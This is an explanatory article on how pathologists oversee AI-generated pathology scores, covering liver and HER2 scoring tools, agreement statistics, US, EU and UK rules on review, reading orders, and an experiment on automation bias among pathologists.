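# Human oversight of AI-generated pathology scores: visual separation, pathologist override and discrepancy reporting

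## What an AI pathology score is and why a pathologist reviews it

Pathologists diagnose disease by examining tissue, and they record many of their findings as scores, such as how aggressive a tumour looks, what share of its cells carry a certain protein, or how far scarring has spread through a liver. They traditionally assign these scores by eye, at a microscope. Software can now compute them from a digital scan of the slide, and an AI score is any grade, stage, percentage, count or category produced this way. A pathologist is expected to check it before it enters a patient's report or a clinical trial's database. Three measures support that check: keeping the software's output visually separate from human judgement, letting the pathologist override it, and reporting cases where the two differ.

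### From biopsy to signed report

In a liver biopsy, a doctor removes a thin core of tissue with a needle. Laboratory staff fix the core in formalin, embed it in paraffin wax, cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick and mount them on glass. Unstained tissue is nearly transparent, so the staff add dyes. Haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), the routine pair, turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other material pink. Masson's trichrome highlights the collagen in scar tissue. In immunohistochemistry, an antibody binds to one chosen protein and leaves a coloured deposit, usually brown, wherever that protein is present.

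A scanner turns the glass slide into a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan that often runs to gigabytes. The pathologist opens it in a program called a viewer, and pans and zooms much as one would switch between microscope lenses. Software usually cannot process such a large image all at once. It cuts the image into tiles, analyses them separately and combines the results, potentially from thousands of tiles, into a single answer for the slide (Zarella, McClintock and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and digital pathology*).

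The viewer shows the software's score as a number or category, often with a coloured overlay on the image marking where the software found a feature. The pathologist considers the score alongside the tissue and the patient's history, writes the report and signs it out, which finalises and releases it. In a drug trial, the scores go into the trial's database.

Many problems can arise before an algorithm runs, because staining strength varies between laboratories and scanners differ in colour and pixel size. Zarella and colleagues point out that pathologists mostly adjust for such variation, but algorithms often do not.

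### Kinds of AI score

The simplest scores are counts and percentages. Ki-67 is a protein found in dividing cells, and the Ki-67 score is the percentage of tumour cells whose nuclei stain for it. PD-L1 scores measure how much of a tumour carries a protein that helps it evade the immune system, and oncologists use them when choosing patients for immunotherapy. A pathologist with enough time could verify these scores by counting cells.

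Other scores are ordered categories. Prostate cancers fall into grade groups 1 to 5 according to how distorted their glands look. Breast cancers are scored 0, 1+, 2+ or 3+ for HER2, a growth-factor receptor on the cell surface, according to how strongly and widely the cell membranes stain. Treatment depends on the category. In the US, according to Precision Medicine Online's *AI Tools Stumped By HER2-Low Breast Cancer Just Like Pathologists, Study Finds*, a 3+ tumour qualifies for HER2-targeted drugs, and a 2+ tumour qualifies if a further test finds extra copies of the gene. Since 2022, tumours scored 1+, or 2+ with a negative gene test, have counted as "HER2-low" and qualified for the drug Enhertu. In 2025 the approval widened to include tumours scored 0 that show some membrane staining.

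A composite stage merges several observations into one number. For example, the liver fibrosis stage reflects several separately measured patterns of scarring but is reported as a single number from 0 to 4, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025).

Other scores predict an outcome, such as the chance that a cancer will return. Zarella and colleagues note that the components of a prostate-grading model can also predict the patient's outcome directly, without first assigning a grade. Pathologists do not read such a figure off a slide, so they cannot confirm it by eye.

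### AIM-NASH, a tool for liver trials

AIM-NASH, made by the Boston company PathAI, scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a serious form of fatty liver disease formerly called non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH). The tool is now called AIM-MASH AI Assist (PathAI, 2025). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified it in February 2025, which means the agency accepts the method in drug trials for a stated use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) qualified it that December and described it as the first AI drug development tool to be qualified (FDA, 2025).

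The tool uses the same four scales as the pathologists who review it.

| Feature | What it is | Stain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | Fat droplets in liver cells | H&E | 0–3 |
| Lobular inflammation | Inflammatory cells among the liver cells | H&E | 0–3 |
| Hepatocellular ballooning | Swollen, damaged liver cells | H&E | 0–2 |
| Fibrosis | Scarring, from none (0) to cirrhosis (4) | Trichrome | 0–4 |

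The first three add up to an activity score between 0 and 8. Trials commonly require a total of at least 4, with at least 1 point for each feature, so a ballooning score of 0 instead of 1 can exclude a patient.

AIM-NASH works in two stages. In the first, convolutional neural networks, a type of model suited to images, label the slide pixel by pixel. One network marks folds, blur and other artefacts so that later steps can exclude them. Others mark fat, inflammation and ballooned cells on the H&E slide and, on the trichrome slide, distinguish scarring caused by disease from the collagen found in a normal liver. The European Medicines Agency records that 76 pathologists supplied 116,346 annotations to train these networks. The networks' labels also form the overlays in the viewer. In the second stage, the software groups the labelled pixels into clusters and links them in a graph that preserves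 their spatial relationships. A graph neural network then converts the graph into a score. Ten liver pathologists provided the scores used to train this network. Some pathologists habitually score higher than others, so the network learned each pathologist's bias during training and leaves those biases out when it scores new slides.

In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, Iyer, Juyal and colleagues (2024) report that the second stage produces a continuous value, which the software then sorts into grades. For steatosis, values from 0 to 1 become grade 0, values from 1 to 2 become grade 1, and so on. Two slides at 1.95 and 2.05 would therefore receive different grades despite being almost indistinguishable.

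In the same study, the tool scored each image ten times and gave the same score every time. No pathologist is that consistent, but this does not show that the scores are right, because the tool would repeat a mistake just as consistently.

### Measuring agreement with weighted kappa

Simple percentage agreement is a poor guide to how well two scorers match. Two people handing out grades at random would still coincide some of the time, and the percentage treats a difference of one grade like a difference of three. Weighted kappa deals with both problems. In its linear form, which the EMA's document uses, it is:

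weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed difference in grade ÷ average difference expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The example below shows two HER2 models scoring the same 1,110 breast cancer images. It comes from a conference poster by McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, *Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models in Assessing HER2 in Breast Cancer*.

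| | Model 1: 0 | Model 1: 1+ | Model 1: 2+ | Model 1: 3+ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 2: 0 | 116 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 124 |
| Model 2: 1+ | 244 | 187 | 2 | 1 | 434 |
| Model 2: 2+ | 33 | 290 | 92 | 10 | 425 |
| Model 2: 3+ | 7 | 1 | 0 | 119 | 127 |
| Total | 400 | 483 | 95 | 132 | 1,110 |

The models agreed on 514 of the 1,110 images (46%), shown along the diagonal. Their scores differed by one category on 551 images, by two on 36 and by three on 9. The average difference is (551 × 1 + 36 × 2 + 9 × 3) ÷ 1,110, or 0.586 of a category.

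The chance figure is calculated by keeping each model's totals but shuffling which image gets which score. Model 2 gave 124 images a 0 and Model 1 gave 132 images a 3+, so shuffling would put about 15 images (124 × 132 ÷ 1,110) in the top right-hand cell, where the real table has 2. Repeating this for every cell gives an average difference of 1.096. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 0.586 ÷ 1.096, or 0.47. Plain kappa, which treats small and large disagreements the same, is only 0.28.

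*Lessons Learned* (Goodman, 2021) gives a convention in which a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 is "moderate" agreement and 0.6 to 0.8 is "substantial". Shah warns in *Liver Biopsy Reads* that kappa measures agreement, not accuracy, so two scorers who make the same mistake raise it. Kappa also doesn't show whether one scorer tends to score higher than the other. The two HER2 models had a kappa of 0.47 and disagreed on 596 images, and Model 2 gave the higher score on 575 of them.

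### How far pathologists disagree

Pathologists do not agree closely with one another on the liver features, so a reviewer cannot simply compare the software's score with a known right answer. *Design and validation of a histological scoring system* (2005) introduced the scales and reported the first agreement figures. The table compares these figures with later results, including one set for pathologists who read the same biopsies twice.

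| Feature | Different readers, 2005 validation | Different readers, expert committee (Iyer and colleagues) | Different readers, PathAI test (European Medicines Agency) | Same reader twice, 2020 trial data (European Medicines Agency) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Ballooning | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Fibrosis | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

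Pathologists agree reasonably well on fat and scarring but not on inflammation and ballooning, where agreement has not improved much since 2005. The low figure of 0.23 means that a specialist who scored lobular inflammation a second time agreed with their own first reading only slightly better than chance. Even for fibrosis, agreement can be lower than the table suggests. Pavlides, Birks and colleagues had three pathologists stage 65 biopsies from patients with various liver diseases and found weighted kappas of 0.47 to 0.57 between pairs.

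Inconsistent biopsy readings can affect which patients enter a trial. In *Suboptimal reliability of liver biopsy evaluation has implications for randomized clinical trials*, Davison, Harrison and colleagues (2020) examined 678 biopsies from a trial of a NASH drug and reported that almost half of the patients would have been excluded on the scores of one of the readers. Such errors also make it harder to compare a drug with placebo, because some apparent improvements are only differences in how the biopsies were read.

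Breast cancer scoring has the same problem, though published estimates of agreement vary widely. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status* cites one study in which pathologists across 15 institutions agreed on the four HER2 categories in 28.8% of cases, and another in which agreement was 94.2%. The studies differed in methods and number of readers, so neither figure is a good guide to agreement in any particular laboratory.

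### How far algorithms disagree

*Agreement Across 10 Artificial Intelligence Models*, by McKelvey, Torres-Saavedra and colleagues, is the full study behind the HER2 table above and the best test of whether software can settle the matter. It ran ten independently developed models on the same 1,124 images from 733 patients at one Belgian hospital and compared them with three breast pathologists. Seven of the ten models produced the standard categories.

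In ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 Scoring Interpretation Concordance Across Computational Pathology Models*, pairs of models gave the same category in a median of 65.1% of images, with an unweighted kappa of 0.51. Agreement was 70.4% between pathologists and 64.4% between models and pathologists. The models agreed closely when separating 3+ from all other categories (97.3%, kappa 0.86) and least among the lower categories. This matters because HER2-low tumours make up roughly 45–64% of all breast cancers, according to *Transformer-Based HER2 Scoring in Breast Cancer*.

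The models mostly found the same cancer cells. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that they probably differed in how they interpreted the staining. Some also counted benign cells, or cancer still confined to the milk ducts, as positive. A pathologist can recognise this miscounting by looking at the tissue.

The study had no reference standard (a score taken as correct for comparison), so it cannot show which model was right. Only one of the ten models had regulatory clearance, so the results describe tools under development as much as tools in use. However, all the images came from a single laboratory, and slides from several laboratories would probably have produced more disagreement.

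### What review can add

These figures suggest that pathologists are not fully reliable either. The stronger case for review is that people and software tend to fail in different ways. Software applies its rule the same way every time, but it can go wrong on material that was scarce or absent in training. Of the 1,292 images that PathAI used to train AIM-NASH's fibrosis scoring, only 59 showed stage 0. The company gave rare grades extra weight to compensate. It also listed things that were absent from the models' development, including unknown artefacts, tissue from other organs and slides with very little usable tissue. The European Medicines Agency judged these gaps to be of fairly low relevance because a qualified pathologist always takes part, so its acceptance of the tool relies on the review working.

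A score is also narrower than a diagnosis. *A data-driven approach to decode metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* notes that the designers of the liver activity score said it should not define steatohepatitis, though people often use it that way. The pathologist has to consider everything on the slide together, including signs of other diseases the software was not built to score.

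However, a pathologist who replaces every AI score that differs from their own impression brings back the variability that the software was meant to reduce. Oversight has to catch the software's errors without reintroducing the pathologist's. Visual separation, pathologist override and discrepancy reporting each guard against a different way of failing to do this.

Visual separation means that the viewer and the report clearly show which scores and markings come from software and which come from a person. It is meant to stop a doctor or trial sponsor from mistaking an unreviewed score for a pathologist's judgement. It may also help pathologists notice when they are relying on the software, since people tend to follow automated output even when it is wrong (automation bias). AIM-NASH's overlays, for instance, can be switched off.

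An override is a pathologist's decision to reject an AI score, with or without replacing it. It keeps a score that someone has noticed is wrong out of the patient's report or the trial's results. With AIM-NASH, the pathologist accepts or rejects each of the four scores separately, and the FDA holds pathologists fully responsible for the final interpretation.

Discrepancy reporting means recording and following up differences between the AI score and a pathologist's score for the same case. A single discrepancy means little, because two competent pathologists often differ. The aim is to catch systematic discrepancies, which share a direction, a cause or a group of cases, so that chance does not explain them. These errors look trivial in each case and only show up across many. PathAI's monitoring plan for AIM-NASH therefore tracks how often scores differ by one point and by two, and provides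 for investigation of significant shifts. If pathologists' scores drift towards those the software shows them, recorded discrepancies will fall and the tool will appear to be improving even though it has not changed.

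## What the rules require of laboratories and manufacturers

Some rules on checking an AI score are binding law, some are conditions of accreditation, and some are advice from professional societies. A regulator can keep a product off the market or stop a laboratory from testing, and an accrediting body can withdraw its approval from a laboratory that fails inspection. The binding rules are mostly written on the assumption that a qualified person will look at the score, but they rarely specify what the reviewer should do or how many of the software's mistakes the reviewer should catch.

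In most jurisdictions, the manufacturer is generally responsible for the software and the claims on its label, the laboratory for using the software properly, and the pathologist who signs the report for the diagnosis.

### FDA conditions on pathology software

In the US, the FDA authorises a product for an intended use, which names the specimens it may analyse, the output it gives and the people who may use it. Software that helps a pathologist reach a diagnosis from whole-slide images falls under regulation 21 CFR 864.3750, which sets conditions, called "special controls", that every product of this type must meet.

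eCFR's *Pathology Instrumentation and Accessories* requires the label to describe the software as an adjunct, meaning an aid to the usual method, and to tell users to combine it with a complete standard-of-care evaluation of the image. A pathologist who looks only at the spot the software marked is therefore not using it as intended. The label must also describe situations in which the software may fail, such as poor image quality or patient groups that were scarce in its training data.

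Under another control, users are to "employ appropriate procedures and safeguards" so that their interpretation is valid. The only example given is quality control measures. The regulation for slide scanners contains nearly the same sentence and assigns this responsibility to "a qualified pathologist". Both regulations require a human reviewer but set no standard for the review.

Manufacturers must also test how the intended users perform with and without the software. For Paige Prostate, which marks suspected cancer on prostate biopsies, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images. According to *Paige Prostate*, the consultancy Innolitics' copy of the FDA's decision summary, the software raised the share of cancers they detected by an average of 7.3 percentage points. It made no statistically significant difference to how often they correctly cleared benign slides. The regulation doesn't require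 manufacturers to measure how often pathologists notice the software's errors, which a laboratory relying on their review would want to know.

The FDA's documents are more specific about what the pathologist does with each product.

| Product | Output | Pathologist's part |
|---|---|---|
| Paige Prostate (2021) | "Suspicious" or "not suspicious", with one marked location | Reviews the whole image and decides on a diagnosis, then switches on the output and re-examines the slide if the two differ |
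| Galen Second Read (2025) | Flag, cancer-likelihood score and heatmap on slides from cases first called benign | Confirms the flag, rejects it or seeks more information |
| Ventana Virtuoso HER2 (2011) | HER2 score | Verifies agreement with the software's score |
| ArteraAI Prostate | Ten-year risk of cancer spread and of death from prostate cancer | Confirms that the image contains cancer, then reviews, approves and releases the report |

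With the first two products, the pathologist makes a diagnosis before seeing any output. In its clearance of Galen Second Read, the FDA (2025) also states that the results must not be used to rule out cancer or replace the pathologist's assessment. But both products look for cancer and do not grade it, so they are an imperfect model for overseeing grades and percentages.

The HER2 product is closer to that case. Its clearance, as copied by Innolitics, instructs the pathologist to "verify agreement" with the software. Roche's *Digital pathology image analysis algorithms* uses similar wording for a newer HER2 product that counts gene copies. It makes the pathologist responsible for verifying agreement by "employing appropriate controls" from the test's method sheet. Such controls normally show whether the stain worked. They don't establish whether the pathologist should recount the cells or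 just glance at the overlay, or how large a difference counts as disagreement.

ArteraAI Prostate has a separate regulation because it predicts an outcome, which a pathologist cannot confirm by eye. To limit the risk of wrong results, the FDA relied mainly on the product's measured performance and on clear instructions. In a study of 886 patients, cancer spread within ten years in 28.1% of those the software classified as high-risk and 3.3% of those it classified as low-risk. Only 72 of the patients were African American, and the agency advised taking this into account when using the estimates for that group. For this kind of score, pathologist review mostly consists of checking that the right image was analyzed and that the report is fit to release.

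The FDA had authorised only seven algorithms that analyse whole-slide images by April 2026, according to Innolitics' *AI/ML in Digital Pathology and the Software-as-an-IVD Paradigm* (2026). The authorisations are also narrow. Paige Prostate and Galen Second Read are both authorised for images from one model of Philips scanner, so a laboratory with a different scanner cannot assume that the FDA's review covers its use. AIM-NASH entered drug trials as a qualified drug development tool instead, and the FDA and the European Medicines Agency set their own conditions on pathologist review.

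### US laboratory rules

The Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) are the federal law under which US laboratories obtain certificates to test patient specimens. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme. CLIA regulations require a qualified person, normally a pathologist, to sign each tissue pathology report and make the laboratory director responsible for the overall quality of testing. Before reporting patients' results, the laboratory must confirm that an FDA-cleared test performs as the manufacturer claims. If the laboratory modifies the test, it must establish the performance itself.

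CLIA also sorts tests by complexity and requires more highly qualified staff for more complex tests. The blog Discoveries in Health Policy (2026) reports that the FDA's database lists Paige's system as high complexity. This classification affects who may run the test, but it does not specify how a pathologist should review the output.

Federal rules are much more exact for cervical smears. CLIA limits one person to screening 100 slides in 24 hours and requires rechecking at least 10% of the cases that screening staff call negative. It has no equivalent for AI scores on tissue slides, so the laboratory director has to decide how much checking is enough.

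The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits laboratories and has CMS approval to inspect them under CLIA (CAP, *CAP Puts Patient Safety and Regulatory Clarity at the Forefront*, 2025). Its inspectors use checklists that CAP updates every year. The December 2025 edition revised the digital pathology section, and a member of the checklist committee told Newitt (2026) that one reason was to keep up with changes in algorithms and AI.

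The changes the College of American Pathologists (CAP) has described mostly concern images and data. In a CAP podcast (2025), Earle Collum, who chairs its accreditation council, explained that laboratories must link every scanned slide to the right patient and validate or verify images they transmit elsewhere. They must also include digital pathology in their quality management system, for instance by monitoring scanning failures and comparing diagnoses made on glass with those on screen. That comparison could reveal a poor scanner but not a poor algorithm, because a pathologist makes both diagnoses.

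Collum described the new edition's statement on AI as a reminder that users may not put CAP's checklists through AI tools, because the text is CAP's intellectual property. The statement has nothing to do with patient care, so a laboratory shouldn't cite it as a rule on overseeing AI scores.

The checklist is more definite about where a pathologist reviews a score than about how, so an inspector can check the location more easily. Newitt reports that when a pathologist regularly reads images away from the laboratory, the patient's report must identify the site by an address or a code. A site with its own CLIA certificate counts as a separate laboratory. According to the College of American Pathologists, CMS still lets pathologists do most types of remote review under the main laboratory's certificate, but CMS announced an end to this for digital cytology (the study of loose cells rather than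 tissue) from March 2026.

New York State has its own permit system, and its standards apply to laboratories that test specimens from the state. The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) introduced two standards for whole-slide imaging in February 2026. The first requires the laboratory to validate that the digital image includes all the tissue visible on the glass slide, so that a licensed pathologist can reach a result from it. The laboratory director must approve the validation. The second standard requires a way to rescan a slide when the pathologist asks.

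Only the guidance to the first standard mentions AI, noting that algorithms used to aid diagnosis "may require approval" from the FDA. Neither standard covers how a pathologist reviews an algorithm's output. The right to a rescan still helps with oversight, since a pathologist who suspects that blur or missing tissue caused a wrong score can have the slide scanned again.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the only one of these laws that deals directly with a reviewer's tendency to trust software too much. Its Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems and places duties mainly on the provider, which for pathology software is usually the manufacturer. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

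- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

For a scoring tool, this means the pathologist must at least be able to reject a score. A viewer that passed every AI score into the final report, with no way to change it, would be hard to reconcile with Article 14. The duty on automation bias is vaguer. A provider might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, or with a viewer that hides the AI score until the pathologist has recorded their own. Article 14 does not specify a method, although these two could have very different effects.

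Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, here hospitals and laboratories. A deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If a laboratory discourages pathologists from overriding the software, or gives them too little time to look at the slide, an override button alone will not satisfy the article. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep the logs they control for at least six months and report serious incidents. A laboratory that substantially modifies a high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties.

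The two articles require that someone competent can oversee the system and step in, but neither requires a person to review every score. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where in most cases two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for diagnosis and sets no minimum time or accuracy for a reviewer.

### Which date applies to diagnostic software

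These duties do not yet apply to pathology software. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules for diagnostic software until 2 August 2028 through an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the 2 December 2027 date applies to "stand-alone" systems, which the Act lists by use in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics. The later date, in 2028, applies to AI in products already covered by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I. A pathology algorithm belongs to this second group even if it is sold as a separate program, because it is itself a regulated diagnostic product. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* confirms the 2028 date for in vitro diagnostics, the legal category for tests on samples taken from the body.

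The manufacturers' trade association MedTech Europe (2026) wanted the AI requirements built into existing device law and objected to parallel obligations under two frameworks, but lawmakers kept both frameworks. The dispute was about who enforces the requirements and how often a company must prove the same thing, so it is not evidence that manufacturers oppose human review.

Under Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. Article 14 may therefore never apply to software that a laboratory buys before August 2028, but the laboratory can ask for the oversight features that Article 14 requires in the purchase contract.

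### The diagnostics regulation in the meantime

Until then, the main EU law for this software is the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which has applied since May 2022. It sorts products into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Software for diagnosing or staging cancer generally falls in class C, so an independent assessor called a notified body must examine it before sale. Older products can stay on the market during a transition period if their manufacturers meet certain conditions.

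Under the IVDR, the manufacturer must show that the product performs as claimed, identify its intended users and reduce the risk of errors in use. These duties can lead to good oversight. If the manufacturer's evidence depends on a pathologist checking each score, the instructions should say so, and a laboratory that skips the check is using the product in a way nobody has tested. However, unlike Article 14, the IVDR does not provide a power to override or mention automation bias.

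An exemption in the IVDR also lets hospitals build software for their own use without assessment by a notified body, if they meet other conditions. The AI Act classes these products as high-risk only if an outside body must assess them, so software built this way may fall outside Article 14. The laboratory would then be both manufacturer and user, and no outside party would check that its pathologists can review the scores properly.

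Many European laboratories follow ISO 15189, the international standard for medical laboratories, which requires authorised staff to review results before release but also allows automated release under criteria that the laboratory sets. The standard was written for medical laboratories in general, so an accredited laboratory must still decide for itself what reviewing a HER2 score or a fibrosis stage involves.

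### United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates diagnostic software there under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which predate modern image-analysis AI and have no equivalent of Article 14. Northern Ireland follows the IVDR.

The MHRA's most relevant statement on oversight is a set of ten advisory principles for machine learning in medical devices, published jointly with the FDA and Health Canada in 2021. Under one of them, developers should focus on how well the person and the software perform together, instead of testing the software in isolation. This is close to the FDA's requirement for a study with and without the software, but manufacturers in Britain have no specific legal duty to follow the principle. That may change, as the MHRA set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on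 new rules for AI in healthcare.

The Royal College of Pathologists cannot make law either. In its 2018 recommendations on digital pathology, it concentrates on whether pathologists can diagnose as safely from a screen as from glass slides, and advises each pathologist to validate their own digital reading. This validation does not show that a pathologist can spot a wrong AI score on an image.

### Professional advice

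Albert (2025) reports that CAP's AI committee is writing a guide to algorithms, from development to monitoring and reporting, which it plans to submit to a journal in 2026. It advises laboratories to validate AI tools rigorously, even those the FDA has approved, and to check for bias and changes in the patient population. This advice goes further than the checklist changes CAP announced in December 2025, but inspectors cannot fail a laboratory for not following advice in a journal article.

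In Europe, *Digital transformation of pathology* (Eloy, Fraggetta and colleagues, 2025) sets out recommendations from an expert group appointed by the European Society of Pathology. The recommendations are intended to guide safe adoption and help departments obtain resources. Resources affect oversight because a complete evaluation of every slide takes a pathologist's time, whether or not the software has already scored it.

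## Deciding when the pathologist sees the AI score

The rules mostly leave manufacturers and laboratories to decide when the pathologist sees the AI score. The timing matters because of automation bias and the related problem of anchoring, in which the first number a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it. A pathologist who would have put a Ki-67 score at 12% might settle on 20% after seeing an AI score of 22%. The report would show only that the pathologist and the software roughly agreed.

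### Four reading orders

With an independent read first, the pathologist scores the slide and records the result while the viewer hides the AI score, then sees the AI score and decides on a final one. With the AI score first, the pathologist sees the score before opening the slide, for example in the list of waiting cases. In a concurrent read, the slide and the AI score appear on screen together. When AI is a second reader, the pathologist finishes the diagnosis, and the software then flags cases where its result differs.

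| Reading order | Cost in time | What it protects against | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent read first | A full unaided read of every case, plus a second look | Anchoring of the pathologist's first judgement | Initial, AI and final scores |
| AI score first | Probably the lowest | Delay to urgent cases, if the software sorts the queue | AI and final scores |
| Both together | Probably less than an unaided read | Oversights, and inconsistent scoring between pathologists | AI and final scores |
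| AI as second reader | A full unaided read of every case, plus a second look at flagged ones | Findings the pathologist missed | The original diagnosis, the flag and any revision |

Paige Prostate's instructions require the pathologist to read the slide independently first, and Galen Second Read is also used as a second reader. With AIM-NASH, the pathologist accepts or rejects the software's proposed scores, which is closer to a concurrent read. Experiments often use concurrent reads too. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), eight pathologists read slides either unaided or with the software's probability score and a heatmap.

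Developers do not always say whether pathologists should see the AI score before or after their own reading. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, an evaluation of software that grades prostate biopsies, lists first reading, second reading and sorting a busy queue as possible uses without choosing among them. The study tested the software without pathologists using it, so its accuracy figures cannot show which order is better.

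Recording the pathologist's initial score matters as much as protecting it from the AI's influence. If a laboratory has only the AI score and a matching final score, it cannot tell whether the pathologist agreed with the AI or deferred to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review from a related field, advises recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, then checking for changes from correct to incorrect as well as from incorrect to correct. Having the pathologist score each case before seeing the AI score provides all three records. Using the AI as a second reader provides nearly the same information, if the laboratory also keeps the AI results that did not trigger a flag.

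Second reading suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a biopsy contains cancer. It is harder to apply to grades, because someone must decide how large a difference to flag. Pathologists often differ by one stage when scoring liver fibrosis, so flagging every one-stage difference would send back many cases, but flagging only two-stage differences would miss one-stage errors that can decide whether a patient enters a trial.

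Nobody appears to have timed all four orders in pathology, but a trial on lung tissue allows a rough estimate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. Assistance cut the median time per case by 18.3%. If an unaided read takes 100 seconds, an assisted one takes about 82. Reading independently first would take the full 100 seconds plus the time to compare the two scores, making it at least 22% longer than the assisted read.

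### The Rosbach experiment

The most detailed evidence on automation bias and anchoring in pathology comes from a single online experiment. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) first reported the experiment, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) added the analysis of anchoring. The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one non-physician member of pathology staff. More than half had over 15 years' experience.

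Each participant estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. Half the patches in each round had a ten-second countdown, with the image blurring after 7.5 seconds. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended.

Pathologists routinely estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, and the estimate can affect treatment. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, and the researchers used 25% tumour cells as the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist overestimates the percentage, the laboratory may run the test on an unsuitable sample and miss a mutation.

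The researchers used a working model's own errors rather than planting any. They had trained the model on only one of the three image collections that supplied the patches. It was highly accurate on about half the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

| | No time pressure | Time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error working alone (percentage points) | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Mean error with AI (percentage points) | 11.74 | 12.23 |
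| Correct estimates overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in those overturned estimates (percentage points) | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Average reliance on AI (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

AI produced a statistically significant improvement in overall accuracy. To measure automation bias, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the correct side of the 25% line. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been correct without AI moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. In another 29, correct AI advice fixed a wrong first answer. AI therefore reduced the average error, but participants who crossed the line to follow it were wrong more often than right, which a laboratory measuring only average error would miss.

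The 7% figure is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the software was right, so it should not be read as the chance that a pathologist follows wrong advice. The rate must have been higher among estimates where the participant was initially right and the software was wrong.

The design could also have inflated the count. Every participant worked alone in the first round and with AI in the second, and no comparison group made both sets of estimates alone. Pathologists often change their minds between readings, so some of the 38 reversals might have happened without AI. But the 7% rate is within the range of 6% to 11% that, as Rosbach and colleagues point out, an earlier review found in other areas of medicine.

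Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it raised the mean error in the overturned estimates by about eight percentage points, and participants relied on the AI more across the whole task. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in frequency. The countdown also differs from a working day, in which the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting.

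More experienced participants relied on AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four bands of experience, a total difference of 0.18 between participants with less than five years and those with more than 15. Only two participants were in the lowest band, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Relying less on AI is also a disadvantage when the software is right.

Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on AI a little less, while those who were more confident with AI on screen relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale once AI was available. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they checked the score independently.

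### Measuring the pull of an AI score

Researchers measure how far advice moves someone with a figure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30% tumour cells, the software gives 50%, and the pathologist settles on 40%. The pathologist has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the pathologist adopted the software's estimate.

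The figure goes above 1 if the pathologist moves past the advice and below 0 if they move away from it. It is undefined when the initial estimate equals the advice, because the formula would divide by zero. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always falls between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the pathologist moved by the sum of that distance and the distance remaining between the final estimate and the advice. The table shows how the two versions differ.

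| Initial | Advice | Final | Weight of advice | 0-to-1 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 50% | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 50% | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 50% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 50% | 20% | −0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last row, the pathologist moved away from the advice, but the 0-to-1 version counts this as partial reliance. It also counts any ordinary variation between two readings as reliance, so a laboratory that adopts this version should also check the direction of each change.

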